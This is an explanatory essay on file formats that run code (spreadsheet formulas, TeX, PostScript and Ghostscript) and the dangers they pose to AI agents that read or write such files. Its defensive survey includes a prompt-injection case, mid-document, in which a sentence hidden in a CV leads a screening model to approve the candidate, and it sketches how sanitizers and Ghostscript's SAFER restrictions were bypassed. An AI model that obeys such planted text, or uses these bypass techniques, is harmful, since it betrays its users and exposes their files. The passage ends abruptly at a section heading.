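# Data formats that execute code, and what they mean for AI agents

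## How a data file can act as a program

Files in several common document and data formats can contain instructions as well as content such as text, pictures or tables, and the software that opens them carries out those instructions. People are usually taught to be more careful about running a stranger's program than about opening a stranger's document, but opening one of these files can also run a stranger's instructions. The consequences have grown now that AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a file editor or a command line, open and write such files on people's behalf.

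A harmless example needs one line of plain text, saved in a file with the ending .csv (for "comma-separated values", a bare-bones format for tables):

```
6,7,=A1*B1
```

A text editor shows those ten characters, while a spreadsheet program shows 6, 7 and 42. The file is identical in both cases, but the spreadsheet program treats the third entry as an instruction to multiply the first two.

An interpreter is a program that reads a file and carries out the instructions in it. A spreadsheet program is an interpreter for a file containing a formula, but a text editor is not. The formula is the mildest kind of active content, which is any part of a file that makes the program opening it do more than display it. Whether a file acts as a program therefore depends on what opens it. In *Computer Viruses*, an early formal study of programs that copy themselves into other programs, Cohen (1987) made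 the general point that "information only has meaning in its interpretation".

JSON, a notation for passing data between programs, borrows its syntax from JavaScript, so some programmers loaded JSON files by running them as JavaScript. *The Principle of Least Power* (Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn, 2006), a draft for the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), records a reader's complaint that the sender could put any JavaScript in the file.

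A format can also gain active content after people have learned to trust it. When email was plain text, a hoax named Good Times warned that terrible things would happen to anyone who read a certain message. Experts rightly dismissed it, because plain text could not hijack a mail program. *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) recalls that within a few years mail programs began to accept formatted messages with executable parts, which made such an attack possible.

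### What no checker can decide

The formula above multiplies once and stops, but other formats offer repetition, decisions and memory. A format is Turing-complete when it can express any computation that a general-purpose programming language can, given enough time and memory. Evans shows in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that three instructions are enough: add one to a stored number, subtract one from it, and jump to another line of the program if it is zero. Adding a single feature can make a format Turing-complete. SQL, the language of database queries, became Turing-complete when its designers added a clause for recursive queries, as Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues note in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*.

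A format that can express any program makes its files harder to predict. *The Rule of Least Power* (Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn, 2006), the finished version of the W3C draft, points out that anyone can see what `print "2+2"` will do, but that you would typically have to run an arbitrary program in a Turing-complete language to find out what it does. This is a problem for a mail filter or a safety check in front of an agent, which has to find out before anything runs.

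The halting problem is the task of determining whether a program will finish or run forever. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no checker can do this correctly for every program. Running the program and watching does not work, because a program still going after a million steps may stop at the next one. Turing's argument rules out every other method too. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that gives the checker its own text and then does the opposite of the verdict, looping forever if the verdict is "finishes" and stopping if it is "runs forever". Either verdict would be wrong.

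Evans also extends this limit from whether a program will finish to whether it will do harm. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether it will ever alter another file. We could take any program P, redirect everything it writes to a scratch area that the system discards, and add an instruction after its last line that does alter a file. The combined program alters a file exactly when P finishes, so the checker could be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. In the early 1950s Henry Rice proved a general version, now called Rice's theorem, which says that if the answer to a question about what programs do is yes for some programs and no for others, no checker can answer it correctly for all of them. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether a file contains a certain word, which a search tool can always answer.

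Cohen's *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) reaches the same result for viruses with a shorter argument, using a program that runs the virus detector on itself and spreads only if the detector clears it.

These theorems prove less than people sometimes think. Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle run a program until a memory state repeats, but this is impractical because a machine with just 16 kilobytes has 2^131,072 possible states. Evans also points out more useful limits. The theorems rule out a checker that is right about every program, but not one that is nearly always right, or one that refuses every file it cannot show to be safe, including some harmless ones. They also do not rule out running a program while restricting what it can change.

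### Computing power and capability

That last escape works because computing power and capability are separate. A capability is something an interpreter lets a file do to the outside world, such as read another file, fetch a web address or start a program. Cohen's 1987 paper gives the extreme case of a system that can only display a file, and so cannot modify any file, whatever the displayed file contains. Jon Hanna made the same distinction in a comment on the W3C draft. He noted that JavaScript in a web page can do more good and more harm than XSLT, a language for transforming documents, although both are Turing-complete. The difference comes from the browser, which gives JavaScript access to browser features and sometimes to operating system features, and not from the language itself. The final W3C text left this point out, but it matters to anyone reading the text as security advice.

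A file that loops forever in an interpreter that offers it no capabilities only wastes processor time until somebody closes the window. A formula language with no loops can still leak data if it includes a function that fetches a picture from a web address. If a formula can build the address from the text in a neighbouring cell, the request sends that text to whoever runs the web server. This is exfiltration, the sending of private data to someone who should not have it, and it takes almost no computation. A checker could easily spot the function if the checker's author had thought to look for it.

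Languages that are not Turing-complete can also consume a great deal of computing. In *A Theory of Templating Languages*, Gregorio (2007) recalls writing, in a specification for patterns of web addresses, that the patterns avoided trouble such as the "billion laughs" attack because they were not Turing-complete. That attack uses a tiny XML document whose nested abbreviations expand into enough text to exhaust the computer's memory. A correspondent replied that the definitions behind the attack are not Turing-complete either, and Gregorio conceded the point.

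The six kinds of format differ in how much they can compute and in what they can reach. TeX (the source of a physics paper) and PostScript (a page sent to a printer) are full programming languages, and their reach depends on the engine that runs them and its settings. The macro languages in office files, such as an invoice template that fills itself in, are also full programming languages, and they usually have wide access to the user's machine. An SVG drawing, such as a company logo, describes shapes but may also contain a script, and whether the script runs depends on where the drawing appears. Spreadsheet formulas, such as those in a household budget, range from arithmetic to functions that contact the web. YAML, a notation for settings files, has no loops, but some programs that load it will build almost any object the file names.

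### Weird machines and language-theoretic security

The designers of most of those formats meant the file to compute. Security researchers use the term "weird machine" for computation that nobody intended. *What are Weird Machines?*, a reading list hosted at Dartmouth College, traces the phrase to a 2009 conference talk. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019) credits the idea to Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth.

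Bratus and colleagues illustrate weird machines with `printf`, a C function that prints text according to a template. The template looks like data, a sentence with gaps for numbers, but one seldom-used code in it makes the function store a number in the computer's memory. Where programmers let outsiders supply the template, the outsiders could write to parts of memory that were never meant to be exposed. Each such effect serves as one instruction, and a carefully arranged input can combine many of them. On this view, an exploit is a program for the machine that the target accidentally contains, and it proves that the target can compute something its makers thought it could not. Weird machines can also arise between components. *Weird Machine Compositors* (2026) applies the idea to platforms that chain AI steps, where two stages that are each correct alone may compute something unintended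 when run in sequence.

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, is a programme for removing such machines. Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson, Bratus and Anna Shubina set it out in 2011, building on work that Patterson and Robert Hansen had presented in 2005. LangSec's home page, *The Tower of Babel*, attributes the insecurity of the internet to improvised input handling, in which checks are scattered through a program and mixed with the code that acts on the input. LangSec's remedy is for designers to keep the input format as simple as the task allows, and for a program to check its whole input against an exact definition of that format before acting on any of it. Sassaman and colleagues treat computing power as a privilege, to be granted as sparingly as access to files.

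They also require that two programs handling the same input read it the same way. Their example is the certificate used to verify a website's identity. Given a certificate with several names, the OpenSSL library returned only the first, Internet Explorer accepted two banks' names, and Firefox accepted any name.

LangSec's strongest claim is that recognising valid input is undecidable for a Turing-complete format, so no amount of testing will get it right. Rice's theorem shows this is true if "valid" means "will behave as expected", but it is not true if "valid" means "grammatically correct". A database can always tell whether a query is well formed before running it, even in the versions of SQL that are Turing-complete. The practical advice still holds, and Hansen and Patterson's modest version is to define the small, safe subset of SQL that an application needs and reject everything else.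 But LangSec is mainly a theory of computing power, so it helps much less with the loop-free formula that fetches a web address, where the input is simple, valid and exactly what the format's designers provided for.

### AI agents and the two directions

AI agents are a different kind of reader. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes how agents plan, call tools, read untrusted data and act on the results. An agent asked to summarise a folder of reports might list the files, convert each one to text, read the text and write a new document. At every step, the language model receives the user's request and the material from the files as one stream of text.

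Prompt injection exploits that. It is text in a model's input that the model follows as if its user had written it, and it is indirect when it arrives in a file, page or message. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter's system that scores job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the system to approve it for interview, and the model does so. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists other carriers, including emails, calendar events and desktop notifications.

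The name "prompt injection" invites a comparison with SQL injection, in which an outsider types part of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the outsider's text separately from the command, so the database never runs it. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. Processors have the same underlying problem because they keep code and data in one memory, but their hardware can mark parts of that memory as non-executable. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds no widely adopted equivalent for language models. LangSec's full check does not help much either, because an instruction hidden in a CV is still valid text.

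In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes rankings of software risks, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). By August, criminals were developing indirect injection tools aimed at agents (Underhill, 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*). *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) covers research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may be the same one repeated.

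The damage a prompt injection can do depends on the tools the agent can use. David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives a range from data exfiltration to remote code execution, in which an outsider runs a program of their choice on someone else's computer.

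Files that compute can harm an agent in two ways, and the first is when the agent reads them. Somebody sends the agent a file, and the agent opens it with a tool that turns out to be an interpreter. For example, if the agent compiles a TeX paper to see the finished pages, the TeX engine runs whatever commands the source contains, with whatever file and network access the agent's environment provides. This can do harm without prompt injection, since the model may never have seen the harmful line and may have done exactly what its user asked. An extractor, which is software that turns a document into plain text without running its active content, avoids this danger, but it still passes the hidden sentence in the CV to the model.

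An agent can also write a file whose active content runs when someone or something else opens it. Suppose an agent gathers customers' comments into a .csv file and one customer has typed `=6*7`. The agent copies the comment exactly, and the manager who opens the file in a spreadsheet program sees 42 instead. Here too, nobody hijacked the model. Injection makes this worse, because planted text can lead an agent to write active content that no user asked for. In either case, the interpreter runs with the rights of whoever opened the file, often on a machine the agent cannot reach, so restricting the agent's own environment doesn't protect that person.

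## TeX and LaTeX documents

TeX, created by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, is the standard typesetting system for mathematical documents. Most authors use it through LaTeX, a much larger set of commands built on top of it. An author writes a plain text file that mixes ordinary sentences with commands, most of which begin with a backslash. A program called a TeX engine then compiles the file by carrying out the commands and producing finished pages.

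Researchers often send each other TeX and LaTeX files and rarely think of them as programs. TeX's advocates even listed the absence of macro viruses among its advantages over Microsoft Word, according to a footnote in *Are Text-Only Data Formats Safe?* (Checkoway, Shacham and Rescorla, 2010), a paper that presents a TeX virus.

A macro is a named abbreviation that the engine replaces with its definition. If a file contains `\def\greet#1{Dear #1,}`, the engine turns `\greet{Ada}` into "Dear Ada,". All of LaTeX consists of such macros. TeX also has counters and tests, and a macro can call itself, so a document can repeat a step until some condition fails. This complete file prints the numbers from 1 to 5:

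```
\newcount\n  \n=1
\loop
  \number\n\space
  \advance\n by 1
\ifnum\n<6 \repeat
\bye
```

The `\advance` line adds one to the counter, and the `\ifnum` line sends the engine back to the start of the loop while the counter is below 6. Without that test, the document would never finish compiling. TeX can do everything Evans's three-instruction machine can, so it is Turing-complete. Its counters stop at about two billion, but a macro can hold a longer number as a string of digits, so the practical limit is memory.

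### What a TeX document can reach

A TeX document can also read other files, which lets an author keep each chapter of a book in its own file. It can write files, which the table of contents relies on. TeX typesets the table before it reaches the chapters, so it saves their page numbers during one run and reads them back in the next. Where the settings permit, a document can also run shell commands (the commands a person would type at a terminal), for example to sort the index with another program.

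By default, TeX Live, the main collection of TeX software on Unix systems, lets a document read any file that the person running TeX may read, but write only in the folder where TeX is running and its subfolders. Shell commands may run only "a very few known-safe programs" by default, according to Web2C's *tex* (2026), the engine's manual page. The `-shell-escape` option permits every command and, according to the manual, is only for trusted documents.

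That short list is only as safe as the programs on it. Karl Berry, who maintains it, explained the criteria in the log of a 2025 change to the configuration file (Berry (2025), in *texlive[73918] trunk*). The listed programs have no features for starting arbitrary other programs and no exploitable bugs, "to the best of our knowledge". The maintainers would like to permit several more programs, including LaTeX itself, but have kept them off the list because a permitted program that can start others would undo the restriction.

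TeX distributions and engines have had flaws despite this care. *Arbitrary code execution in TeX distributions* describes CVE-2016-10243, which let a TeX file run an attacker's code under two distributions, TeX Live and MiKTeX. Ubuntu's *USN-7985-1* (January 2026) announced fixes for several more flaws. One had let documents make arbitrary network requests, which an attacker could have used to send out sensitive information.

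### A document that copies itself

The virus that Checkoway and colleagues built needed no such flaw. They targeted MiKTeX on Windows XP because MiKTeX was the most common Windows distribution and then put no limits on where a document could write. Windows XP ran any script in a user's Startup folder at login, so a document could get a program to run by writing a script there.

The virus worked in two stages. When somebody compiled an infected document, TeX wrote an exact copy of the document to a temporary file and placed a script in the Startup folder. At the next login, the script took the virus's lines out of that copy, searched the administrator's folders for other TeX documents, and inserted the lines near the end of each one. The TeX part was 21 lines long. The virus did nothing except spread, although the script could have downloaded and run any program. The published version leaves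 out most of the script.

Keith McMillan had designed an earlier TeX virus for a 1994 master's thesis. It altered the start-up file of the text editor Emacs and spread when the user browsed a folder in Emacs. By 2010 the main Unix distributions no longer let a document write to that file, so Checkoway and colleagues expected only leaked information on Unix, not a complete takeover.

Knuth pays people who find bugs in TeX, and Checkoway and colleagues knew of no bug that would let a document escape its intended restrictions. But their virus wrote files exactly as TeX allows, so an audit of the engine's code would have found nothing to fix. The previous section described this gap in language-theoretic security.

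Checkoway and colleagues point out that malicious code can enter a LaTeX document through its reference database, where even an author who checks the paper before compiling it may not notice the code. BibTeX, the usual program for reference lists, reads the database and produces LaTeX code, which the TeX engine then reads as part of the document. BibTeX copies the text of one type of database entry straight into that code, so any commands there run no matter which references the author cites. Authors often download whole databases without reading them through.

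Style and class files, which set a document's appearance, can also carry code. In 2010 the main public TeX archive held 1,080 user-contributed LaTeX packages, and most users never opened the ones they installed. Checkoway and colleagues describe how an attacker could tamper with a popular package on one of the archive's many mirrors, or submit a new package that claims to implement a conference's formatting rules. They did neither, so they have evidence that TeX would run malicious code in a package, but not that anyone had planted it.

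### Fourteen websites

Checkoway and colleagues then tested 13 web-based LaTeX previewers, sites that compile strangers' LaTeX on their own servers and return a picture or a PDF. Six handled single equations, six handled whole documents, and one was MathTran, an Open University service designed with security in mind. They also tested one previewer for METAPOST, a language for drawing diagrams that often end up in LaTeX papers.

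The researchers tried nine techniques on each LaTeX previewer. Two tested whether a visitor could tie up the server with an endless loop, and the other seven were different ways to make TeX read a file on the server. All nine worked on four sites, eight worked on six sites, and five worked on one. Only two worked on ScribTeX, an online editor, and none worked on MathTran.

The researchers deliberately kept their tests mild. To test whether they could read files, they requested only files of no security importance, such as the one that holds the server's name. To test loops, they defined harmless macros and ran a loop that printed "before after before", then ran one endless loop to see whether the site would cut it off. On mathURL, one of the equation sites, they could read only the submitted text and the files LaTeX had made from it, and they did not know whether other files could be read.

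The researchers never tried to write a file on any of the LaTeX sites. The introduction to their experiments mentions successful file-writing attacks on most of the services, but those attacks are listed as "unevaluated" in the evaluation, which is the more reliable account. We therefore don't know how serious the worst case was, because writing files could matter much more than reading them. If a server runs programs from the same folder where it stores its finished images, a visitor who can write a file there can run a program on the server.

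The METAPOST previewer was more vulnerable than most. Its operator, Troy Henderson, had let the researchers experiment freely, and they found that a visitor could read and write files with METAPOST's own commands. METAPOST also accepts TeX code for labels, so every attack that had worked on Henderson's LaTeX previewer worked there too.

Checkoway and colleagues reported the flaws to the operators, who all responded well. Several changed their security policy or took the previewer down.

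### Why the filters failed

Many of the equation previewers already filtered submitted text for dangerous commands, either removing them or refusing the input. The filters differed in quality, but all six sites had overlooked the same built-in command for opening files.

A better list would not have solved the problem, because a filter checks the text before TeX processes it. TeX macros turn one piece of text into another, and a document can even change the rules TeX uses to tell commands from ordinary text. A document can therefore assemble a forbidden command from harmless-looking parts after the filter has finished, so the command runs without appearing in the file. Whether a document will read a private file is a question about its behaviour, so by Rice's theorem no filter can answer it correctly for every document.

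The list of commands to block is also long. The core of LaTeX alone defines seven commands for reading another file, and add-on packages bring more. An operator could instead permit only commands known to be harmless, but Checkoway and colleagues doubted that anyone could do this reliably from outside the engine. The list of permitted commands would have to be large for the previewer to be useful, and the filter would still have to recognise commands exactly as TeX does. Sassaman and colleagues' website certificates raised the same problem.

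The operator of the mathURL previewer took a cleverer approach, redefining two familiar file-reading commands inside TeX so that they were harmless however a document spelled them. Disguising those commands no longer worked, but the operator still had to know which commands to redefine, and left unchanged the internal command that all of LaTeX's file-reading macros depend on. If the operator had redefined that one, most of the file-reading attacks would have failed.

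MathTran took the idea further by running on Secure plain TeX, a rewritten version of Knuth's basic command set that permits only typesetting commands. The engine will not run a file-reading command, even if the document disguises it. The only trick that still worked was to leave the formula and set ordinary text, which gains an attacker nothing. Checkoway and colleagues rated MathTran the most secure previewer they examined. Its approach resembles the remedy that Hansen and Patterson proposed for SQL, except that the restriction is inside the interpreter. The drawback is a much smaller language, which would hardly suit a site for whole documents, because its users expect to load packages, and packages need many of the commands that MathTran removed.

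ScribTeX compiled whole documents without restricting which TeX commands they could use. Its operator set TeX to refuse files outside the document's own folder and ran it in a jail, a part of the operating system that contained only the files TeX needs. Users could write any command, however disguised, without reaching any sensitive files. The two techniques that worked were endless loops, and a timeout of a few seconds made those almost harmless.

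The first half of ScribTeX's defence, the `openin_any` setting, no longer works in current software. TeX Live (2026) announced that the setting "no longer has any effect" and that its programs now accept every filename for reading, because as far as anyone knew, nobody had ever found a use for any value except the permissive one. ScribTeX had found one, and a mailing-list post, *openin_any = p in texmf.cnf*, called the strict value absolutely necessary for services such as ShareLaTeX, which compile files from arbitrary users. The post also reported that the strict value stopped one of the engines from compiling even a trivial document on the writer's machine, which helps to explain the maintainers' view. An operator who relied on the setting alone would lose the protection on upgrading, and would need the jail.

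### Indico in 2019 and 2026

The same failure occurred in Indico, which universities and laboratories use to run conferences, while its developers were actively maintaining it. Speakers type in abstracts, and Indico can compile them with LaTeX into a printable programme. The text passes through a sanitizer, a filter that strips or neutralises dangerous commands, before it reaches the TeX engine.

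In 2019 an outside audit found a vulnerability in Indico's LaTeX sanitizer. According to GitHub's *GHSA-67CX-RHHQ-MFHQ* (2019), users could get unsafe LaTeX commands past the sanitizer by putting them in an abstract or a talk description. The commands could read files on the server, including Indico's configuration file, but as far as the developers knew they could not write files or run code. Indico fixed the flaw and turned LaTeX off by default, so that it ran only where an administrator had set a path to the engine.

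The sanitizer failed again in 2026, with worse consequences. MITRE's record of CVE-2026-33046, *Indico discloses local files resulting in Remote Code Execution through LaTeX injection* (2026), attributes the flaw to weaknesses in TeX Live and "obscure LaTeX syntax" that the sanitizer did not catch. Crafted LaTeX could read files on the server or run code with the rights of the account that ran Indico. An attacker needed only low-level access and no help from another user. The flaw affected versions before 3.3.12, but only where the administrator had switched on LaTeX, which the 2019 change had turned off by default. As of 24 March, the day after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation.

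MITRE recommends upgrading Indico to 3.3.12 as soon as possible, or turning LaTeX off temporarily. It also strongly recommends running the engine in a container, which isolates TeX from the rest of the server. In *SECURITY UPDATE*, Indico's developers call the container the only supported way to use LaTeX from then on. They had repaired the sanitizer twice and no longer wanted anyone to depend on it alone.

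Isolation takes some work to set up, although less than some administrators feared. In *Podman installation for Latex*, Juan asked on Indico's forum whether the update would work without the container, since the server had only two processor cores and 4 GB of memory. Juan was told that a container adds almost no load and that running TeX outside one is "much more risky", and then installed Podman without trouble. Setup may be harder for administrators who already run Indico inside Docker, another container system, because they may have to give Indico's container extra privileges before it can start the one for TeX. Brookhaven National Laboratory announced in *Temporary Feature Impact* (24 March 2026) that it had switched off PDF programmes, printable timetables and LaTeX-made badges until it had a containerised setup.

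Moodle, which schools use to run online courses, had a similar problem a year earlier. The part of Moodle that displays TeX formulas sanitized them poorly, which put files at risk on any site where the pdfTeX engine was available. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-7781* (2025) rates the severity of this vulnerability, CVE-2025-26525, at 8.6 out of 10.

These cases show that such failures kept recurring for sixteen years after Checkoway and colleagues explained the cause, including in a project whose developers had already had an outside audit. The cases can't be used to estimate how often sanitizers fail, because nobody issues an advisory for one that works.

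### Compiling a stranger's document

An AI agent that compiles a paper for its user is in much the same position as the previewers. *The TeX Live Guide* (Berry, 2024) advises anyone processing untrusted input to use a new subdirectory or a chroot, a Unix facility that makes one folder look like the whole disk. If the agent uses a new subdirectory, a hostile document can write only there and has nothing to overwrite. But TeX Live lets the document read everything the agent's account can read, including a password file elsewhere on the disk. A chroot or a container that holds only the paper also protects such files.

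Cutting off the network does not always stop a LaTeX document from leaking data. *Can You Accept LaTeX Files from Strangers?* (2021), a follow-up to the 2010 paper, presents a LaTeX package that collects data about the system and hides it in the finished PDF. The engine needs no connection, because the data leaves when somebody shares the document. An agent that compiles a paper and posts the PDF to a shared folder would leak the data itself, and nothing unusual in the pages would warn it. Designers therefore have to decide what the engine can read before they consider its network access.

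The agent also chooses the options when it runs TeX. Some documents fail to compile because they need a program that is not on TeX Live's approved list. The quickest fix is `-shell-escape`, which lets any code in the paper, its style files or its bibliography run any command. The agent's designers can prevent this by giving it a compiling tool without that option.

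## PostScript files and the programs that convert them

A person who compiles a TeX paper chooses to run a TeX engine, but PostScript files often run without anyone deciding to run them, because software that previews or resizes pictures passes the files to an interpreter in the background.

Adobe introduced PostScript, a programming language for describing printed pages, in the 1980s. A word processor turned a document into a PostScript program, which the printer ran to draw the pages. Encapsulated PostScript (EPS) is a variant for single pictures, such as a chart in a paper.

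### Drawing a page with a loop

PostScript keeps its working values on a stack, a pile where items come and go only at the top. A number in the program goes on top of the pile. An operator takes the values it needs off the top and puts back any result, so `3 4 add` leaves 7. This complete program draws a sheet with five ruled lines:

```
%!
100 100 500 {
  dup 100 exch moveto
  500 exch lineto
  stroke
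} for
showpage
```

The `for` operator takes the three numbers and the block in braces. It counts from 100 to 500 in steps of 100 and puts the current number on the stack before each run of the block. Here the number is a line's height above the bottom of the page, in points (72 to the inch). On the second run it is 200:

| Code | Stack afterwards, top on the right | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| (start of run) | 200 | `for` has supplied the height |
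| `dup` | 200 200 | copies the top value |
| `100` | 200 200 100 | adds the left edge of the line |
| `exch` | 200 100 200 | swaps the top two values |
| `moveto` | 200 | moves the pen to 100 across, 200 up |
| `500` | 200 500 | adds the right edge |
| `exch` | 500 200 | swaps the top two values |
| `lineto` | (empty) | plans a line to 500 across, 200 up |
| `stroke` | (empty) | draws the line |

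The other four runs do the same at other heights, and `showpage` then outputs the sheet.

PostScript also has variables, tests, and a `loop` operator that repeats code until the program exits the loop. Like TeX, it is Turing-complete. A PostScript program can read and write files and start other programs. According to *CVE-2024-29510*, an analysis by the security firm Codean Labs of a flaw in one PostScript interpreter, starting a program is as normal in PostScript as in a scripting language such as Perl.

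### What PDF kept and added

PDF, Adobe's later format, kept PostScript's way of drawing but dropped general programming from its pages. A PDF page is a fixed list of drawing instructions, so a PDF of the ruled sheet would contain five separate lines instead of a loop. A viewer can therefore show page 40 without first processing the 39 before it.

PDF still includes a small subset of PostScript for calculations such as converting one colour into another. The subset has arithmetic and conditional tests but no loops, so every calculation finishes. Fonts inside a PDF contain short programs that draw the letters. Adobe also added JavaScript, which a viewer such as Acrobat can run to total an order form. It added actions that run when the user clicks something or opens the document, including one that launches another program. Viewers differ in how much of this they support, and many ask the user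 before running it or refuse to.

Software that reads a simpler language can still be unsafe. Security NEXT's *PDF処理ソフト「Ghostscript」の深刻な脆弱性* (2026) describes CVE-2026-39919, a flaw in how the interpreter Ghostscript handled JPEG 2000 pictures. If the parts of a picture had different resolutions and used fewer than eight bits per value, Ghostscript could write past the memory it had set aside. A crafted PDF could use this to run code, although the picture contained no program. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and version 10.08.0, released in September 2026, fixed it.

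### Ghostscript and its SAFER restrictions

Ghostscript, first released in 1988, interprets PostScript and PDF and converts documents between formats. It began as a fairly obscure Unix tool for communicating with printers. Web applications now use it to process files that strangers upload, and according to Codean Labs, the software that generates attachment previews in chat programs and cloud storage often runs it.

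A file uploaded by a stranger deserves less trust than one from your own word processor, so Ghostscript's developers added a set of restrictions called SAFER, which recent versions turn on by default. SAFER stops a document from starting other programs and lets it open files only in permitted folders. On a standard Linux installation, these include the folders that hold Ghostscript's fonts and resources, as well as `/tmp`, where many programs keep temporary files.

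A document can therefore list, read and write files in `/tmp` without breaking any rule. On a server that converts uploads, `/tmp` might contain another customer's document. The risk depends on what else the server keeps there, and an operator who has never heard of Ghostscript is unlikely to have considered that.

SAFER's second weakness is that its checks are part of Ghostscript itself, so they work only as long as the document cannot tamper with Ghostscript's memory.

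### CVE-2024-29510

In 2024 Codean Labs found that a document could do that in versions 9.50 to 10.03.0. The flaw was in `uniprint`, an output option that produces commands for many printer models. Each model has its own commands, so `uniprint` fills in templates with numbers, such as the distance to move the print head. A PostScript document can choose its own output option and settings, even under SAFER, so it could supply the templates.

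Ghostscript passed these templates unchecked to a function that works like `printf`, so a document could read and write memory much as outsiders could in Bratus and colleagues' example. This is called a format string bug, and programmers have known about it for decades. The standard C library often includes protections against it, but Ghostscript used its own formatting function here.

Ghostscript stores the SAFER setting as a value in memory. PostScript has no command to turn SAFER off once it is on, so the restrictions hold as long as documents are limited to PostScript's own commands. But a document that can write to that memory can change the value directly, which removes the restrictions for the rest of the run and lets the document start any program that the account running Ghostscript may start.

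Codean Labs' demonstration file was also a valid EPS image. Someone could upload it to an image conversion service, or embed it in a LibreOffice document so that opening the document would run its code.

Codean Labs reported the flaw on 14 March 2024, and Ghostscript's developers fixed it in version 10.03.1 on 2 May. Codean Labs published the details and a working exploit on 2 July. The following week, SecurityWeek's *Attackers Exploiting Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in Ghostscript* reported attacks on real systems. The evidence for these attacks is thin, because SecurityWeek relied on one person, Bill Mill, a developer at ReadMe, and named no victims. Anyone who had installed the May update was already protected from this flaw.

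Codean Labs' *CVE-2024-29511* describes another SAFER bypass, which Ghostscript had already fixed in version 10.03.0. Ghostscript can include a text-recognition engine, and that engine opened files directly, without applying SAFER's limits.

### More Ghostscript flaws in 2026

In spring 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a language model made by Anthropic, found six more flaws in Ghostscript. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-QA1CT79B · ghostscript* lists them all as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory it has set aside. Two were in the code that runs the drawing programs inside fonts, one was in the code that evaluates mathematical functions, and three were in code that prepares output for printers.

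Trail of Bits, a security firm, checked the findings by hand, rated all six as high severity, and wrote a patch for each one. It sent them to Ghostscript's maintainers on 5 April. A patch came out on 21 May, and Anthropic made the report public on 17 August. Trail of Bits included a file that triggers each flaw in a test build, which shows that the memory errors are real but not that somebody could use them to take over a computer. Anthropic's record doesn't include a version number for the patch, but version 10.08.0 should contain it because that version came out in September.

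Version 10.08.0 also fixed CVE-2026-125396, which defeated SAFER much as the 2024 flaw had. *How We Hacked the Pipes* (Yibelo, 2026) traces it to the code that loads Type 1 fonts, an older PostScript font format. Ghostscript kept using memory after releasing it, and a crafted document could exploit this to write arbitrary data anywhere in Ghostscript's memory, including the part that controls SAFER. Ken Sharp, who handled the fix, called the step responsible "an ancient piece of code well known to be a vulnerability".

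Yibelo's firm, pwn.ai, then tried the flaw on about ten common applications. In each one, it got a command to run on the server under the low-privilege account that does the rendering (The Hacker News, *Researchers Demonstrate Ghostscript Sandbox-Escape RCE via Crafted File Uploads in Popular Apps*, 2026). Some of the attacks required no login, including a print job sent to a shared printer queue on Debian 13 and an email attachment that the webmail program Roundcube processed as soon as the recipient opened the message.

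As of 22 November 2026, nobody had reported attacks, but Debian 12 still had a vulnerable version and Amazon Linux had a fix pending. Updating the operating system also does not update separate copies of Ghostscript inside applications or container images. A container still limits the damage in that case, because its isolation does not depend on a value in Ghostscript's memory.

### Image tools that start an interpreter

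Few of the applications that pwn.ai tested obviously ran PostScript. Most reached Ghostscript through a general image library, the usual way for programs to handle pictures.

The best-known example is ImageMagick, a widely used set of tools for converting and editing images. ImageMagick selects a handler for each file based on its contents, regardless of its extension. If the contents look like PostScript, it starts Ghostscript. A website that checks only that file names end in .jpg or .png may therefore still run a stranger's PostScript program if it passes uploads to ImageMagick.

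Yibelo tested how common this is. One set of tests traced 145 harmless calls across 29 image-handling interfaces on Ubuntu 24.04, and some of the calls used an EPS file with a name ending in .png:

| Image library | What happened to the disguised EPS file |
|---|---|
| Pillow (Python) | started Ghostscript once the program needed the pixels |
| imageio and scikit-image (Python) | started Ghostscript through Pillow |
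| Imagick (PHP) | started Ghostscript through ImageMagick |
| libvips, as installed on the test system | started Ghostscript through ImageMagick |
| Qt with an EPS plugin | started Ghostscript directly |
| Matplotlib (Python) | refused the file, but started Ghostscript when its name ended in .eps |
| OpenCV, PHP GD, Jimp, prebuilt Sharp, and the standard Java and Go decoders | did not start Ghostscript |

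It is hard to predict from a program's source code whether and when it will run Ghostscript. With Pillow, opening the file only identified its format, and Ghostscript started when a later line cropped the picture or loaded its pixels. With libvips, the result depended on which components were installed. Searching an application's code for "Ghostscript" would find nothing in either case. In some installations, a list of running programs would not show it either, because ImageMagick can include Ghostscript as a built-in library instead of starting it separately.

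These libraries have their own flaws in addition to Ghostscript's. Pillow 13.0.0 fixed several in October 2026, including some that let a crafted file run commands through Ghostscript, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Flaw in Python’s Popular Pillow Image Library Allows Code Execution* (2026). Yibelo tested the fixed version and found that it still started Ghostscript for EPS files, because Pillow uses Ghostscript to draw them.

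An AI agent that crops a picture for its user would probably use one of these libraries, and neither the user nor the model would see any sign that a program inside the picture had run. Software built around AI models is also at risk. Yibelo's team found image-decoding calls in the source code of three popular image-generation tools, InvokeAI, AUTOMATIC1111 and ComfyUI. This is weaker evidence than a successful attack, because the outcome would depend on what else is on the machine. Operators who never need to convert PostScript or PDF files can remove Ghostscript, which leaves these libraries with no PostScript interpreter to start.

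### ImageMagick's default policies

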